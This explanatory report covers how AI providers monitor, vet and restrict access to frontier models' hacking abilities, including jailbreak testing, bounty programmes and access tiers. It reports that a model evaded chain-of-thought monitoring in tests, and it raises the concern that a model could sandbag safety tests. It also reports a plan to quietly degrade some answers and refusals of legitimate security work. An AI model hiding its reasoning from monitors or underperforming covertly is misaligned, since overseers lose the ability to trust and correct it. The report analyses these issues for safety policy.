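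Looking across a user's history worked better than judging each request separately. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a larger model read them together, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers could still hide a few harmful requests among many ordinary ones, which greatly increased false alarms. The method also requires the provider to know which requests come from the same person, so it is less useful against people who use stolen keys or many accounts.

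Anthropic has changed its data rules to make this kind of monitoring possible. Since the launch of Fable 5, it has required all traffic on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who previously had nothing stored. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it cannot connect those tasks.

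OpenAI now assesses hacking risk across whole operations, including work split between accounts, products and tools. For accounts it considers high-risk, its monitors use more context, and the model follows stricter rules and refuses most of the dual-use hacking work it would normally allow. An attacker who has spent weeks probing the safeguards may therefore find that the model has become less useful. They would have to start again with a new account, which would work only if OpenAI did not link it to the old one.

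OpenAI can also restrict an account's access to advanced capabilities, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business. This depends on the business being honest, and an unauthorised reseller has little reason to help a provider identify its customers.

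Signs that a model is carrying out a long attack by itself are also becoming more important. In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, the highest-scoring group stood out for these signs rather than for the number of techniques it used. In its enforcement, OpenAI now looks for repeated attempts to combine exploits or search for flaws at scale, and its monitors block both for ordinary users. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also cover the steps around an exploit, such as scouting a network and moving through it.

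Legitimate programming agents also run for hours and take many steps. OpenAI warns that its new checks may sometimes stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones that seem unrelated to hacking. A long chain of actions is therefore useful evidence of misuse only when combined with what the actions are and who is requesting them.

### Finding weaknesses first

Providers also test their own models by attacking them. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, or nearly 23 years on a single chip. That figure covers running Astra but not the AI systems attacking it. The attacking systems could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety rules, which gave them a considerable advantage over an outside attacker.

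The automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI also hired four private testing firms and told them which safeguard had stopped each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it had to get the model to do forbidden work without making it much less capable. Because OpenAI's own search had succeeded, the firms' failure shows that such jailbreaks are hard to find but doesn't rule them out.

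OpenAI also retests old jailbreaks on each new model. On a test of known browser flaws, previously reported hacking jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. Testing variations helps OpenAI block related methods that attackers may have saved.

Bounties bring in people with different ideas. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a programme in which outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. Britain's AISI made progress towards one during a brief period of testing, so skilled attackers might still have been able to find one. Amazon found a jailbreak soon afterwards, but it worked only for a narrow range of tasks, so it was not universal. Anthropic has since opened a programme on the platform HackerOne for reports of jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking.

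A jailbreak report helps only if someone acts on it quickly. Anthropic is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and says it will begin work on the most serious jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. OpenAI has a similar round-the-clock programme. Redwood Research had earlier proposed going further, with an automated system that would read jailbreaking forums, test new methods and generate training data for the classifiers.

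The Amazon case gives a rough idea of how long a repair takes. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the export controls came into force, which is fast compared with most software updates. But Fable 5 was offline throughout, and Anthropic had a detailed report to work from. Repairing a jailbreak that an attacker has kept secret would take longer, because someone has to discover it first.

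Investigations of real misuse can also lead to new safeguards. After finding one hacking operation in 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities. The company has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the fixes. Anthropic is also developing its jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would help the companies agree on which reports are urgent.

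Outside testers check the companies' own results and help improve the safeguards. Anthropic says government testers in the US and Britain have materially improved the security of its systems. Their testing gives a provider early warning of what a well-resourced attacker might find, although a few weeks of testing cannot reproduce the persistence of a state agency.

### What the changes cost

Security professionals bear much of the burden because their work often resembles an attack. For example, they may need to write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real before asking a software team to fix it. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards create more friction than it ultimately wants, and plans to reduce that friction partly through exemptions for vetted users.

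Customers can lose trust in a provider that hides its restrictions. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers to requests that appeared to be about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for someone trying to copy the model to learn what triggers the restriction. But researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or test it properly. Anthropic soon made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

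Computing costs depend on how a provider arranges its checks. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic's latest filtering system catches harmful prompts more reliably than the previous one and costs far less to run. OpenAI has taken on a significant new expense by monitoring Astra whenever the model uses tools for a customer. That monitoring mainly checks whether the model exceeds its instructions, so its cost doesn't show how much it costs to prevent misuse.

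Monitoring over time is harder to reconcile with privacy. Redwood Research thought providers should tell people that requests to powerful models are not private. That lack of privacy may be unacceptable or even illegal for banks, hospitals and law firms. The Stack reports that Anthropic's retention rule put off some business customers, and that a month before Anthropic's eventual compromise, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy.

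Under that compromise, eligible customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for patterns of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 without data retention until it was ready. By Anthropic's reasoning, it could not fully monitor those customers for misuse across sessions in the meantime.

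The arrangement works well when a thief has stolen a company's key, because the company wants to be warned. It is less useful when the company is misusing the model, because the warnings go to the people responsible. The real-time classifiers still apply, but protection against slower misuse split into smaller parts depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic selects eligible customers.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Models like Astra write out a chain of thought, a working record of how they reach an answer, which monitors check for signs of misbehavior. When Astra misbehaves, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information. Astra is also better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like 60.9% of the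 time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded.

This finding is mainly about the model's own conduct. For example, OpenAI is concerned that a model could deliberately do badly on a safety test and leave no sign of it in its reasoning. To detect misuse, a provider can also examine the person's request and the model's response. OpenAI's misuse monitors check both, and the activation classifiers do not depend on the model's written reasoning.

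The finding could still matter for misuse in which the requests and answers look ordinary. In the case of the China-based dating-app studio, Claude stayed in character but sometimes identified the harm in its written reasoning. If later models write fewer such thoughts, investigators will have less evidence in such cases.

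## Who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how business customers can check that their special access for security work is active. They ask the model for a working exploit for a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw has been public since December 2025. An approved account may get an exploit that works on a vulnerable copy of the software and fails on a repaired one, while an unapproved account may get a refusal and an offer to build a tool that checks for the flaw instead.

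A criminal could send the same request as a defender, and anyone can claim to be a defender. Providers therefore screen users as well as requests. In a first-hand account in the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), the writer reports that Claude blocked their research in the morning and Anthropic approved them for verified access that afternoon.

An identity check also discourages misuse, because getting a false identity or a stolen account is usually harder than rewording a request, and because the provider has a name to report.

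### What applicants have to show

In August 2026, OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers in place of one. Both companies broadly follow a principle from OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that more powerful or permissive capabilities call for stronger vetting.

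| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defence, such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification, single sign-on |
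| Anthropic, Defense Access | Defence, much as for Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the work; organisations also confirm basic security controls |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government |

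According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, a testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and must show two certified testers, recent evidence of client work and public information about its services. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the two-week target hard to meet.

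Approval relaxes only some safeguards. OpenAI leaves the relaxed mode off until an organisation's administrator enables it for particular people or projects. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, and keeps its biology safeguards in place.

### From a few partners to many

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company began with a much smaller group instead. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how it assembled Project Glasswing, a consortium that included Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing software against such abilities. This is a form of staged release, in which a provider gives a capability to a few users first, then to more over time.

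Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. In June it gave Mythos 5 to existing Mythos Preview users and released Fable 5, which has added safeguards, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

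The US government's export controls then interrupted the process, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

In October, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to all three tiers of its verification programme and began moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, six months after Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected organisations.

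### How OpenAI opened up Astra

OpenAI also planned a staged release of the hacking abilities of Astra, the first model it rated Critical. On 1 September it said that a small group of testers would get them first, followed by Daybreak Blue. The public version, released two days later, could review and patch code, but according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, it refused to write exploits that prove a flaw is real.

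The second stage did not go as planned. In late November, OpenAI was offering Astra with fewer refusals only to organisations in Daybreak Red, the more exclusive tier. Blue members had the same safeguards on Astra as the general public, though OpenAI said it was working on extending the relaxed version to them. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the same restriction, so Blue members who needed fewer refusals had to use another model, such as GPT-6 Sol. Red members also needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work.

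By then Astra had been out for about eleven weeks. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, so many approved defenders had gone without the strongest tool for more than a third of their head start.

### The defender's window

The main argument for these schemes is that defenders have a temporary lead and should use it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument in *The Defender’s Window* in August 2026. In October, OpenAI turned it into policy proposals in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes the window as a brief period when AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage".

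OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to become available worldwide whatever any one company does, so restrictions can only delay this. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* page gives two reasons why defenders can use the delay better than attackers. Defenders can give AI agents their source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones.

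The second advantage depends on keeping attackers away from the frontier models, which is the argument for identity checks, and on giving defenders access first, which is the argument for staged release. In its October proposals, OpenAI also wants governments to require AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and their users to secure the systems they control.

Early access has helped defenders find flaws. Project Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Fixing them is slower. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page reports that AI-assisted research and expert review across 65 open-source projects produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which the projects accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, though some findings may be duplicates or false alarms.

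Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced hacking risk enough. The company launched free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure.

The length of the head start matters most when defenders repair flaws steadily but slowly. Suppose they fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After three months 51% of the flaws are still open, and after six months 26% are. Giving defenders access three months late, so that they have three months instead of six, would leave attackers about twice as many flaws to use when the capability spreads.

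OpenAI has not shown how large the advantage is. Its chart of the window is an illustration, not a measurement or a forecast, and the company sells the tools it urges defenders to adopt. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also cautions that defenders are less free than attackers in how they use AI. For example, a hospital can't let an agent experiment on its live systems, whereas an attacker may not care what breaks.

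### When is a restriction worth its cost?

In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell called this question the "misuse-use tradeoff". Restricting a capability usually prevents some misuse, but it also prevents some legitimate use, and it may prevent more legitimate use than misuse. They argue that a restriction is justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to restrict the capability.

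Writing exploits for known flaws is a good test case for restricted access, since Anthropic blocks it for ordinary users of Fable 5. The harm depends on the flaw and can be very high for widely used software. Releasing a fix is often not enough, because many organisations are slow to install it. Trusted access limits the capability to approved users.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want a model to write such exploits. 990 are defenders whose work is worth $1,000 each, and ten are attackers who would each do $200,000 of damage. Blocking everyone prevents only 70% of the damage, because some attackers find another tool. Vetting lets in 80% of the defenders, but also 5% of the attackers whom a full block would have stopped. Once an open-weight model catches up, blocking everyone prevents only 20% of the damage.

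| Policy | Damage prevented | Defenders' work lost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | $1.40 million | $0.99 million | $0.41 million |
| Allow vetted users only | $1.33 million | $0.20 million | $1.13 million |
| Block everyone, after an open-weight model catches up | $0.40 million | $0.99 million | −$0.59 million |
| Allow vetted users only, after an open-weight model catches up | $0.38 million | $0.20 million | $0.18 million |

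In this example, vetting beats a complete block both before and after the open-weight model arrives, because it keeps most of the legitimate work. But after the open-weight model catches up, vetting does more harm than good if it shuts out more than about 38% of defenders. The calculation assumes that defenders who are shut out do not switch to the open-weight model. If they do, the restriction does less harm.

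In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restrictions prevent very little misuse, because attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind the best closed ones and are unlikely to rely on services where specialist teams watch for abuse. He adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe would make frontier hacking abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

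Saxe's claim about attackers is too strong. Anthropic's September report describes state hackers and criminals who used Claude extensively despite the monitoring. Saxe was also writing in July, when he could say more confidently that no crisis had appeared because the NCSC had not yet reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. But some of those attackers used open-weight models, which supports his point that restrictions on closed models miss part of the problem.

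### Who is left out

OpenAI has criticised schemes that serve only a few chosen partners. In its April plan, it argued that attackers will not wait and that security depends on a wide range of defenders, including local governments. AppSec Santa notes that OpenAI limited its own GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders the same month, so its disagreement with Anthropic was about how many people to admit.

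Small organisations may struggle to use these models even if they qualify for access. The April plan acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run a frontier model for security work themselves. OpenAI plans to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that manage security for many clients. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* warns that this makes the intermediaries responsible for more of the oversight. A careless intermediary could also expose all its clients at once.

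Cost is another barrier. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The money goes first to the United States and then to partner countries. OpenAI reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces at the time, but did not say how many were small or outside rich countries.

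Researchers in poorer countries face further obstacles. A paid subscription, a security key and a professional certificate cost them a larger share of their income. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed reasons for refusal that depend on where an organisation works, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Those concerns are reasonable where a government might seize the tool, but an honest applicant there can't remove them by sending better evidence.

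Independent researchers in any country have a similar problem, because neither company lets individuals apply for the tiers that cover exploit writing. Anthropic admits open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, but only to Defense Access.

One reply is that people can benefit from a vetted team's work without having access themselves. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in a common web browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Shared fixes help much less with software that only one organisation uses. If a small country's tax office runs its own system, a large American company has little reason to look for flaws in it.

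### Companies as gatekeepers

Trusted access gives AI companies considerable power over other people's work. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user describes losing approved access through a technical fault after more than a month. OpenAI's support staff told the user to apply again. The user was then judged ineligible, and the staff said they could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, but it illustrates what can happen when nobody outside the company can correct a mistake.

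Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps someone who sent the wrong document, but Anthropic also makes the second decision.

The companies also have commercial interests in these decisions. OpenAI sells its own security tools and forbids Daybreak members to build their access into services for customers. It directs them to its partner programme instead. A security firm that wants to compete with OpenAI's tools may therefore need OpenAI's permission to use the best model.

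The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review, so Anthropic does not decide alone who may use its models to run test attacks on a power grid. This provides some outside scrutiny, but it also means that a foreign grid operator depends on the US government's judgement. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

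The two companies also treat government users differently. In April, OpenAI was vetting government applicants the same way as commercial ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI's approved users include defence and law enforcement organisations. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might use the capability for other purposes. An organisation that one company turns away might therefore get similar help from the other.

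### Vetted accounts as targets

A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one because the provider has relaxed some safeguards for it. Criminals already steal and resell ordinary accounts, and intruders gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day.

Many of the newer rules are meant to make stolen access less useful. Red Team members must replace their API keys at least every seven days and use login methods that resist phishing. Defense Access members must use such methods from 15 December 2026 and give up long-lived keys. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief elsewhere could not use a stolen key directly.

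Limiting the number of users also helps. If each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their account stolen or abusing it (an invented figure), an organisation with 75 users has a 7.2% chance of at least one incident a year, compared with 2.5% for an organisation with 25 users. Across 2,000 organisations with ten users each, there would be about 20 incidents a year. A provider that admits more defenders should therefore expect some failures and needs to limit the damage from each one.

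Insider abuse is harder to prevent with identity checks, because the insider is who they claim to be. Anthropic requires background checks in its upper two tiers, and in-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. However, Anthropic relies on organisations to attest to many of their own controls. To the model, an approved tester attacking a former employer's network may look much like one doing a paid job.

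Monitoring can catch some of this. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, but it exempts customers who already have an exemption from that rule for its strongest models. Some users with the most relaxed safeguards may therefore be among the hardest to monitor. If OpenAI detects abuse by a vetted user, it can reduce their usage limits, require them to verify themselves again or move them to a lower tier.
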